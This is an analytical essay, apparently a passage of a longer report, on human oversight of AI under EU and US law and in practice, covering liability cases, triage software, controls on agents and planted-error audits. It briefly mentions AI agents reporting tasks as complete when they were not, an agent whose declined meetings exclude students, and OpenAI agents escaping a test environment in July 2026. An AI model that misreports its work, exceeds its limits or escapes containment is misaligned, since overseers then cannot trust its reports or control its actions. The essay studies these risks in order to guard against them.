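The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there are exceptions for policing and border control.

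Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible, while Article 26 requires the deployer to carry it out. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if the system seems dangerous, and tell people when a high-risk system is used in decisions about them. The deployer must keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is short given that someone may not appeal a decision until the following year.

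These duties would rule out the worst arrangements, such as an overseer who has no power to change anything. But Article 26 does not require deployers to measure how many errors their overseers catch. Knowing about automation bias also offers overseers little protection, since people in experiments missed errors even after a warning.

Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer bases a significant decision on the output of most kinds of high-risk system and the affected person thinks the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it covers decisions in which a person played a real part. If a caseworker carefully reviewed the case, the GDPR's ban on automated decisions would not apply, but the agency would still have to explain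 the software's role.

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Parliament approved the delay by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for assessing benefit claims, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products already covered by EU safety law. The stated reason was that technical standards and other support had to be ready first. The amendments became final on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law.

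### Green's objection to oversight policies

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan's School of Information, argues that laws of this kind rest on a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions made only by machines, as Article 22 does. Others require that officials be free to depart from a machine's advice. A third group requires meaningful oversight, for example by people who understand the system and have the power to overrule it. Article 14 is closest to this third approach.

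Green first objects that people cannot do what the policies require. They are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and when they overrule it, they often make the result less accurate or less fair. Training and explanations have not reliably solved this.

His second objection is that if oversight does not work, a policy that relies on it gives governments a reason to adopt systems they should have rejected. An agency can answer doubts about a faulty algorithm by saying that an official always makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software's developer can then blame that official, although they chose the system and she had little chance of correcting it.

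He therefore wants to move the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned oversight is likely to work. The public or its representatives would then review this justification and could reject it.

The AI Act takes a small step in this direction. Article 27 requires public bodies, among others, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and to describe their oversight measures. The article does not require them to test those measures or to get public approval for the description.

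One difficulty with Green's proposal is that claimants could get worse decisions if an agency gave up accurate software because its reviewers were ineffective. Officials who work without software also make mistakes, and nobody asks an agency to prove that their supervisors catch them. Green's procedure can deal with this if it requires the agency to compare the whole arrangement, including its overseers, with what it does now. A system whose reviewers catch very little could then be approved, as long as the agency justified it by the system's own accuracy and did not cite the reviewers as a reason to adopt it.

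### The European regulator's answer

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, accepts much of this diagnosis. Its September 2025 guidance lists assumptions about oversight that the EDPS considers mistaken, including that a system will hand over control when it meets a situation it cannot handle, that explanations always help, and that oversight can make up for a poor system.

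Several of its examples concern people who had little or no power to change the outcome. In 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An outside advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. In Poland, advisers at job centres could formally overrule software that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support. But they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared questions from their superiors.

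The guidance adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need a way to intervene, access to relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that suit their role. The last condition is unusual, because most discussions assume the overseer wants to prevent harm. But Robodebt staff with targets for the number of debt notices had a reason not to check them carefully.

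The EDPS document also advises organisations to treat a system as fully automated if staff rely heavily on its recommendations. This is close to the CJEU's reasoning in the SCHUFA case, although the EDPS says the document does not interpret the law.

The EDPS differs from Green on what to do next. It keeps human oversight as one safeguard among several and concentrates on improving it, with better training, more time and outside audits. Green would first ask whether the agency should use the system at all. The EDPS guidance comes closer to Green's position when it presents, as an option, a proposal by Johann Laux under which organisations would have to justify deploying a system and publish the results of tests of their overseers. Green would make these steps a condition for going ahead.

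### Negligence and the cost of checking

Oversight rules set out what organisations must do before harm occurs. In most countries, a person who has been harmed usually seeks compensation through a negligence claim. She must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused her loss.

American courts sometimes judge what is reasonable with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if it left out a precaution for which

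B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. The right-hand side should count only the harm that the precaution would have prevented.

Suppose a clinic's software reads 10,000 scans a year and misses 20 serious illnesses, each of which causes $50,000 of harm. Having a doctor check every scan would cost $60 a scan, or $600,000. If she caught 8 of the missed illnesses, she would prevent $400,000 of harm, so the clinic would not be negligent if it left out the check. If she instead checked only the 1,000 scans that are hardest for the software and caught 5 missed illnesses, the check would cost $60,000 and prevent $250,000 of harm, so leaving it out would be negligent. On this reasoning, the law requires a human check only when it would prevent more harm than it costs.

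Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the formula does not work for AI. If a hospital uses software because it detects patterns that doctors cannot see, no effort by a doctor could verify its output, so B, the burden of taking precautions, approaches infinity. This is true of checking each result by eye, but the hospital could take other precautions at an ordinary cost, such as testing the software on past patients whose illnesses later became clear or ordering a second kind of scan.

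Htin is more convincing about who bears the blame. A law that demands constant vigilance from an operator puts her in a moral crumple zone, or makes her what Htin calls a "liability sponge". Social workers who use predictive software face this problem whatever they decide. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a child comes to harm, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

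Htin would therefore hold deployers negligent if they assigned a person to oversee an AI system without designing the work around human abilities. Developers would be presumed negligent after an unexplained harm unless they could show they had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Courts could apply this rule more easily than a general duty of care. However, it could protect a company that completed the paperwork and still released a dangerous system, especially since the NIST framework, one of the standards Htin proposes, lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept.

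### Liability for a defective product

In product liability, the victim has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. Htin opposes such strict liability for AI because it could discourage innovation and does not suit systems that change after sale. Its supporters reply that a company that profits from a product should pay for the accidents the product causes, and that victims can rarely find out what went wrong inside the company.

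The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI systems. It makes manufacturers liable for defects that arise from updates under their control, which weakens the objection about systems that change. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date.

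The directive also makes AI cases easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. According to Htin, the court must presume a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to show one. But the claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the company can rebut the presumption.

But the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. The woman in the earlier example could not use it to claim compensation for her lost benefit payments, and no one could use it to claim for discrimination in itself. She might instead claim compensation under the GDPR if the agency had broken Article 22.

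In 2022 the Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with such cases by making fault-based claims, including some for discrimination, easier to prove. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Those claims still depend on national laws, which differ between countries.

### Three ways of assigning fault

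Courts in North America have reached different answers, in different situations, about who is liable for what automated systems do. The simplest answer is that the company using the system is liable. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him that he could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket. The airline then refused his claim because its policy, published on another page of its website, did not allow claims after travel.

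Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in February 2024. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. A small-claims ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would be hard to reject in a similar case.

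The law could also hold the software's supplier responsible for decisions its customers make. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

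Workday gave much the same defence as SCHUFA, that its customers make the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. If the theory succeeds, a supplier could be liable even if every customer had a recruiter who could overrule the software.

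A jury can also divide the fault between the person and the machine's maker. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it while his foot was on the accelerator. The car ran through a junction and killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside a parked vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend.

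Tesla blamed McGee, who admitted he had been careless. He had already settled with the victims. The victims argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had done too little to keep them attentive. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million as punishment. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

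The jury accepted that a driver can be at fault for not watching and that the manufacturer can also be at fault for making inattention easy. In the Tempe case, by contrast, only the safety driver faced criminal charges.

### State rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions, so states have written their own. Some require a human to take part in the decision, some reward companies that include one, and others regulate the result without addressing human involvement.

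| State | Main rule | What it asks of people |
|---|---|---|
| California (privacy rules) | By January 2027, businesses that automate significant decisions must notify people and usually let them opt out. | The rules do not apply if a person is properly involved. |
| California (dismissals) | A law of September 2026 is directed against dismissals by AI alone. | A person must take part. |
| Colorado | A 2024 law on high-risk AI included a right to appeal. Legislators postponed it in 2025 and went on debating its contents. | A person should hear the appeal where this is technically feasible. |
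| Illinois | Since January 2026, employers must disclose their use of AI in employment decisions and must not use it in ways that discriminate. | Nothing specific. |
| Texas | Developers who comply with the NIST framework or a similar one have some protection from liability, according to Htin. | Nothing specific. |

California's privacy rules define proper human involvement. The person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These requirements resemble the European guidance on Article 22 and have the same weakness, because a business can meet all three without showing that the person catches errors.

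The law on dismissals, which came after California's governor vetoed an earlier bill on automated management in 2025, has the same problem of definition. A manager who signs the dismissals that software recommends has taken part in them, so the law's effect will depend on how much more than a signature regulators and courts require.

Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish a bias audit if they use software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. Some of the rest may have ignored the law, and others may not have used such software. Employers could also decide for themselves that their recruiters had enough discretion for the law not to apply, and outsiders could not tell why an audit was missing. A rule that exempts decisions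 involving a person gives companies a reason to involve one, whether or not that person does anything useful.

### Whether a required person changes the outcome

Evidence that people correct AI systems is weak where organisations most need it. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A law that relied on them to filter out discrimination would have failed, even though they had full authority to disagree.

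A person who reviews a decision after someone contests it is in a better position than one who routinely signs decisions off. She sees fewer cases, knows that something may be wrong, and hears from the claimant, who often has information missing from the file. Over a quarter of completed reconsiderations of the main British disability benefit changed the award. People had made many of the original decisions, so the figure does not measure how well reviewers correct software, but it shows that a review can change the result when the claimant takes part. The rights in Article 22 to contest a decision and obtain human intervention may therefore protect people more than a routine signature does. However, they protect only those who complain, and many people who lose a benefit are ill or do not know that they can complain.

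Requiring a person to review each decision may also limit harm by slowing the system down, regardless of her judgement. The Australian department behind Robodebt could send about 20,000 letters a week because staff no longer investigated most cases. If the law had required an official to spend even half an hour on each letter, the department could not have sent so many without hiring hundreds more staff, and the unlawful rule would have affected far fewer people. But such a requirement is expensive, and it slows good systems as much as bad ones.

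The oversight laws do not themselves place blame on the overseer. The AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers, and a company that breaches them can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Air Canada and Workday could not avoid a claim by arguing that someone or something else had made the decision. The EDPS also warns organisations not to make scapegoats of operators. If a system produces more alarms than anyone could handle and a controller misses one, investigators should ask why there were so many.

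Whether a company gains by having a person to blame depends on how the law divides compensation. In the Florida case, each percentage point of fault the jury assigned to the driver reduced Tesla's share of the compensation by $1.29 million. Under the revised EU directive, a manufacturer whose defective product injures someone owes the victim full compensation even if a third party, such as an inattentive driver, contributed to the accident. The manufacturer can then try to recover part of the money from the driver, who is unlikely to have it.

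## Arrangements meant to keep people in control

Liability rules decide who pays for an accident. To prevent one, somebody has to be able to control the system before it does harm. The usual name for the standard this control should reach is meaningful human control, a phrase that campaigners and diplomats first used in the debate over autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a precise definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which sets two conditions:

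- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or operates the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action.

### A triage system that passes one condition and fails the other

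Suppose software in a hospital's emergency department decides the order in which patients see a doctor. The hospital wants to prioritise the patients who would be harmed most by waiting. The software tracks this reason if patients with more dangerous symptoms move up the queue and the order changes when the hospital changes its policy. It meets the tracing condition if, for example, the head of the department knows where the software is unreliable and accepts responsibility for using it.

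Now suppose the software learned from old records in which women with heart attacks waited too long, and therefore ranks them too low. Suppose also that the head of the department discovered this in testing and switched the software on anyway to shorten the queue. The system meets the tracing condition, because she understood the problem and made the choice, so the hospital knows who is responsible. It fails the tracking condition, because it does not respond properly to the danger these women are in, and her understanding of the problem makes them no safer.

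Conversely, if the software ranks patients well but everyone who understood it has left the hospital, it meets the tracking condition and fails the tracing condition. Staff may not notice the problem until a new disease arrives and the rankings go wrong.

A system can also respond to immediate reasons while missing broader ones. Baum and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that slows for every pedestrian but doesn't account for its owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the triage software might be right each time it puts a sicker patient ahead of an old man with a sprained wrist, but he could end up waiting eleven hours, which the hospital never intended.

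These conditions are hard to measure. Tracking depends on what a system would do if people's reasons were different, and nobody can observe that directly. The hospital could test part of it with 200 pairs of invented patients who differ only in one dangerous symptom. If the software ranked the more urgent patient higher in 170 pairs, it would score 85%. But there is no agreed passing score, and the test covers only the symptoms someone thought to include. There is also no agreed test of how much a person must understand to meet the tracing condition.

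People may also disagree about whose reasons count. A manager might want the software to meet a target for average waiting times, while a doctor wants it to find the most urgent cases. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that a system should respond to good reasons, not simply to whatever motivates the people in charge. His view gives a reason to reject the manager's target if it endangers patients, but it does not make control easier to measure, because people must first agree on which reasons are good. The two conditions are therefore more useful for finding clear failures than for certifying that a system is under control.

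### Setting limits before an agent acts

Baum and colleagues apply this standard to AI agents. They argue that people should set an agent's scope, limits and stopping conditions before it starts, because it then takes many small actions, with no single point at which to make the important decision.

In their example, a secretary agent declines many meetings over a week for the head of a research group, each time for a sensible reason, such as a full diary. Students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the people it turns away are students. The group head considers supervising them one of her main duties and would object to this pattern, but she could not have seen it in any one refusal. The agent might also send an unpublished manuscript to six people, each time for a good reason, and confidential work would end up circulating widely.

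A human secretary would learn what matters to an employer from professional training and conversation. The employer cannot rely on an AI agent to do the same, so she has to give it written instructions. Baum and colleagues divide these instructions into four kinds.

| What she sets | Possible instruction |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Answer routine messages, and put students ahead of the press. |
| Limits of authority | Arrange meetings, but never send out unpublished work. |
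| Considerations for unclear cases | Protect confidentiality and the group's reputation. |
| Triggers for handing back control | Stop and ask if a request is unfamiliar, the stakes are high, or refusals to students exceed three a week. |

A person who delegates work to an AI agent cannot foresee every exception to her instructions. For example, she might let the agent decline unexpected press requests, but want to hear from a journalist who is also an old collaborator. So she checks the agent's work periodically and revises the instructions. These checks may also reveal preferences she had never put into words.

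Giving an agent instructions does not ensure that it follows them. Developers can train it to do so, build limits into how it chooses actions, or restrict it from outside, for instance by denying it access to certain files. Outside restrictions matter because they do not depend on the agent interpreting an instruction correctly.

This approach addresses a weakness of approving actions one by one, but people may not write good rules, as Yan's experiment with standing rules showed. That experiment covered one simulated day, so it did not test whether rules improve with revision. Several students will also have lost their meetings before anyone sees the pattern and revises the rules.

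Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person supervising one or more agents in a familiar setting. It does not yet cover agents that negotiate with one another, several people who share oversight, or an institution that acts as the supervisor. Hospitals and benefits agencies would often fall under the last two cases. The account identifies someone who owes an explanation after a harm, but it does not settle who must pay compensation. It also does not give the people affected the legal standing or money to object.

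An organisation could also create an illusion of control by keeping impressive rules and inspection records that nobody uses. Baum and colleagues therefore want systems in which people can express their reasons, compare the agent's record with them, and change the rules quickly. They think today's agents probably fall short of this. One study they cite found eleven kinds of failure in working agents, including reports that a task was complete when it was not.

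They conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses of agents that cannot meet these requirements. This is a sensible default when a mistake could do lasting harm. However, as with Green's proposal, the agents should be compared with the people they would replace, who may make more serious errors.

### Remedies for inattentive reviewers

When an agent does hand a decision back, the person receiving it has to judge it well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, argues that oversight makes the overseer less capable and lists ways to prevent this. The paper does not test these remedies, and some of the best evidence comes from studies older than AI agents.

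One remedy is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the machine's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people think when they make a decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals.

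In the forcing versions, participants answered before seeing the AI's advice and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they asked. In other versions, they immediately saw the advice with an explanation, or had no AI. The table shows how often they chose the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice with explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
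| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

With forcing, people chose correctly more than three times as often when the AI was wrong, but still much less often than people without AI. Forcing did not improve results overall. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% with a plain explanation, so forcing may also have led them to reject some good advice. The three forms of forcing did not differ reliably, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a short wait.

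People found the forcing versions more complex. Forcing helped people find the ingredient to remove whether or not they enjoy mental effort, but on the complete task, which included choosing a replacement, it reliably helped only those who do. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forms of forcing failed in another experiment, in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations.

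Having reviewers record their own view before seeing the machine's therefore seems best suited to decisions where the machine's errors are serious and the reviewer has time to think. It also leaves a record of how often reviewers change their minds to match the machine. It doesn't work for a system that takes hundreds of small actions an hour, because nobody can form a separate opinion about each one.

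Selective friction deals with this by slowing people down only when an action matters. Before a large payment, for example, the system might ask the clerk which assumption her approval rests on. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much friction can overload people and make them perform worse. The experiment with meals supports making people think, but it did not test whether they think harder when such prompts are rare. Yan's participants, at least, did not become stricter when they saw fewer prompts.

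In batch review, the agent completes a unit of work and then presents all the changes together. This can expose a pattern that is invisible in single actions, such as the refusals to students. The closest evidence comes from the Magentic-UI studies, where people who reviewed finished work still accepted many wrong answers. A batch also has to be easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking an answer took less effort than working it out. Batch review suits drafts and changes that can wait, because it cannot prevent a payment that has already gone out.

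Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and doing it without. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested a similar arrangement in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). In a flight simulation, people who took back an automated task for ten minutes noticed more of the automation's failures afterwards than people who had only monitored it. This is good evidence that a period of manual work can restore attention for a while. The EDPS also describes a proposal to rotate auditors and review panels so that they don't grow too close to the organisation they check.

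Regular practice without AI is meant to preserve skills over months and years. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' handling of the aircraft was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and working out what to do next. The study did not test whether practice would help, but it suggests that a caseworker should practise deciding whole claims, not just filling in the forms.

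Separating roles means the person who reviews an agent's work should not gain from approving it. For example, a manager with a target for closed claims should not check the agent's refusals. Adding a second reviewer is not enough if both have the same incentive. Jan Schikora's *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011) describes a bribery experiment in which officials who decided in pairs behaved more corruptly than officials who decided alone. The experiment did not involve AI, but employees who review an agent may also share an interest in approving its work.

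The EDPS distinguishes two ways to use a second reviewer. The second reviewer can check the first one's decision, or both can judge the case without seeing each other's answers. Judging independently keeps the second reviewer from anchoring on the first one's answer, but both reviewers have to do all the work.

### An audit with planted errors

An organisation can plant errors to test whether its reviewers catch them. Airport security already does this. According to the EDPS, software adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags at unpredictable times and immediately shows the screener whether she caught each one.

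The feedback may also improve performance. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007) that people missed far more targets when targets were rare. Short retraining sessions with many targets and full feedback reduced these misses when targets became rare again. The sessions worked by making people more willing to report a target, which can also increase false alarms. Reviewing an agent's actions takes more than spotting an object in a picture, so the benefit may not carry over fully.

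Suppose a company plants 100 serious errors among its agent's requests over a month, with safeguards that prevent any of them from taking effect, and its reviewers catch 14. The best estimate of their catch rate is 14%, but the true rate could be higher or lower because chance affects the result. The standard exact method gives a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 22%. The lower end is the rate at which reviewers would catch 14 or more of the errors 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which they would catch 14 or fewer 2.5% of the time.

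Even at the top of that range, the reviewers miss more than three-quarters of the errors, so the company does not need a larger sample to know that the review is failing. If the agent makes 50 real errors of this kind a month, about 43 get past the reviewers, with a plausible range of 39 to 46.

An organisation that finds its reviewers have approved an AI agent's errors should stop relying on human approval to catch them. Until it has a better safeguard, it should withdraw the agent's permission to take irreversible actions, or have people carry them out. It should also recheck recent approvals, since similar errors have probably got through. This follows from Green's proposal that organisations show their oversight works before they rely on it.

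Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. The right response depends on when and why people miss them. If reviewers do well for the first half-hour and then badly, shorter shifts may help. If they do badly from the start, the request probably leaves out something they need to know, or they lack the skill to judge it. After making a change, the company should repeat the audit and restore the agent's permissions only if the catch rate reaches a level it chose beforehand.

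The company must also count false alarms, and the planted errors should resemble the agent's real errors. Even then, the audit may overstate how well the reviewers perform, because planting errors makes errors more common.

An audit in which ten reviewers each see ten planted errors is a poor basis for judging individuals, because a reviewer who catches none could still have a true catch rate of up to about 31%. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers might reuse the results to evaluate staff. Reviewers would then have a reason to focus on passing the test instead of preventing harm.

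### Machines that review machines

Another option is to give part of the review to software. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks where no judgement is needed, such as whether a payment amount matches the order. They also mention "guardian agents", which could watch for signs that human oversight is weakening.

Software does not get tired, as the classifier in Anthropic's experiment showed, and it is easier to audit. A company could test a machine reviewer on 10,000 planted errors overnight, and if it caught 90% of them, the margin of error on that rate would be only about 0.6 percentage points.

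That precision can mislead, because the machine may have the same blind spots as the agent it reviews. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and a machine reviewer catches 90% of the errors in its tests. If it did equally well on the agent's errors, 10 would remain. But if 30 of the 100 come from a misunderstanding that both systems share, the reviewer catches none of those and 90% of the other 70, leaving 37. The audit would reveal this only if someone had planted that kind of error.

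Somebody also has to answer for the reviewing system. If it approves a harmful action, the agent's provider may blame the reviewer's provider, and the deployer may blame both. Baum and colleagues argue that the person who sets an agent's rules and the company that supplies it can each owe a full explanation for the same harm. They reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed quantity to be divided between people. The same reasoning would apply to whoever chose the machine reviewer and whoever built it. The deployer should name someone with the authority to suspend both the agent and the reviewer, and should be cautious about test results from a company that sells both.

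### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Alexandra Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli argue that some agents should not exist, however good the human review. They are concerned with systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits people have set. Their main argument is that the risks to people grow as people give up control, because an error can lead to further actions before anyone stops it. They favour agents with partial autonomy, over which people keep some control.

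One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers wrongly indicated that many Soviet missiles were on their way. Staff discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. The example is a strong argument against letting a machine launch missiles by itself, but it is less relevant to an agent that sorts email.

The case for allowing autonomy is strongest when an agent has proven reliable and people can undo its actions. Suppose an agent files 10,000 messages and puts 1% in the wrong folder. If each mistake takes two minutes to fix, correcting all 100 takes three hours and twenty minutes. Having someone approve every message beforehand, at ten seconds each, would take almost 28 hours.

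Both conditions are harder to meet than they sound. An email sent to the wrong person cannot be undone, because nobody can make the recipient forget it. Actions that are easy to undo one at a time can also add up to lasting harm, as when a student goes a whole term without supervision. To rule out a rate of serious errors above one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, a system must handle about 30,000 cases in a row without a serious error. That record may no longer apply after the developer updates the model or the company gives it a different kind of work.

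The two positions are closer than they appear. Mitchell and colleagues do not want to prohibit agents that file messages within fixed limits, and a strong record on reversible tasks does not justify unlimited authority. The main disagreement is about capable agents whose safety depends on the barriers around them holding. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026, so developers who rely on containment should have to show that it works.

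A ban on autonomous AI agents would be hard to enforce and would rule out their safe uses too. Autonomy could instead be granted gradually, but an organisation that comes to depend on an agent may be reluctant to restrict it after a bad audit. Deployers can reduce that risk by granting autonomy for one kind of action at a time and by keeping enough trained staff to do the work if they have to withdraw that autonomy.
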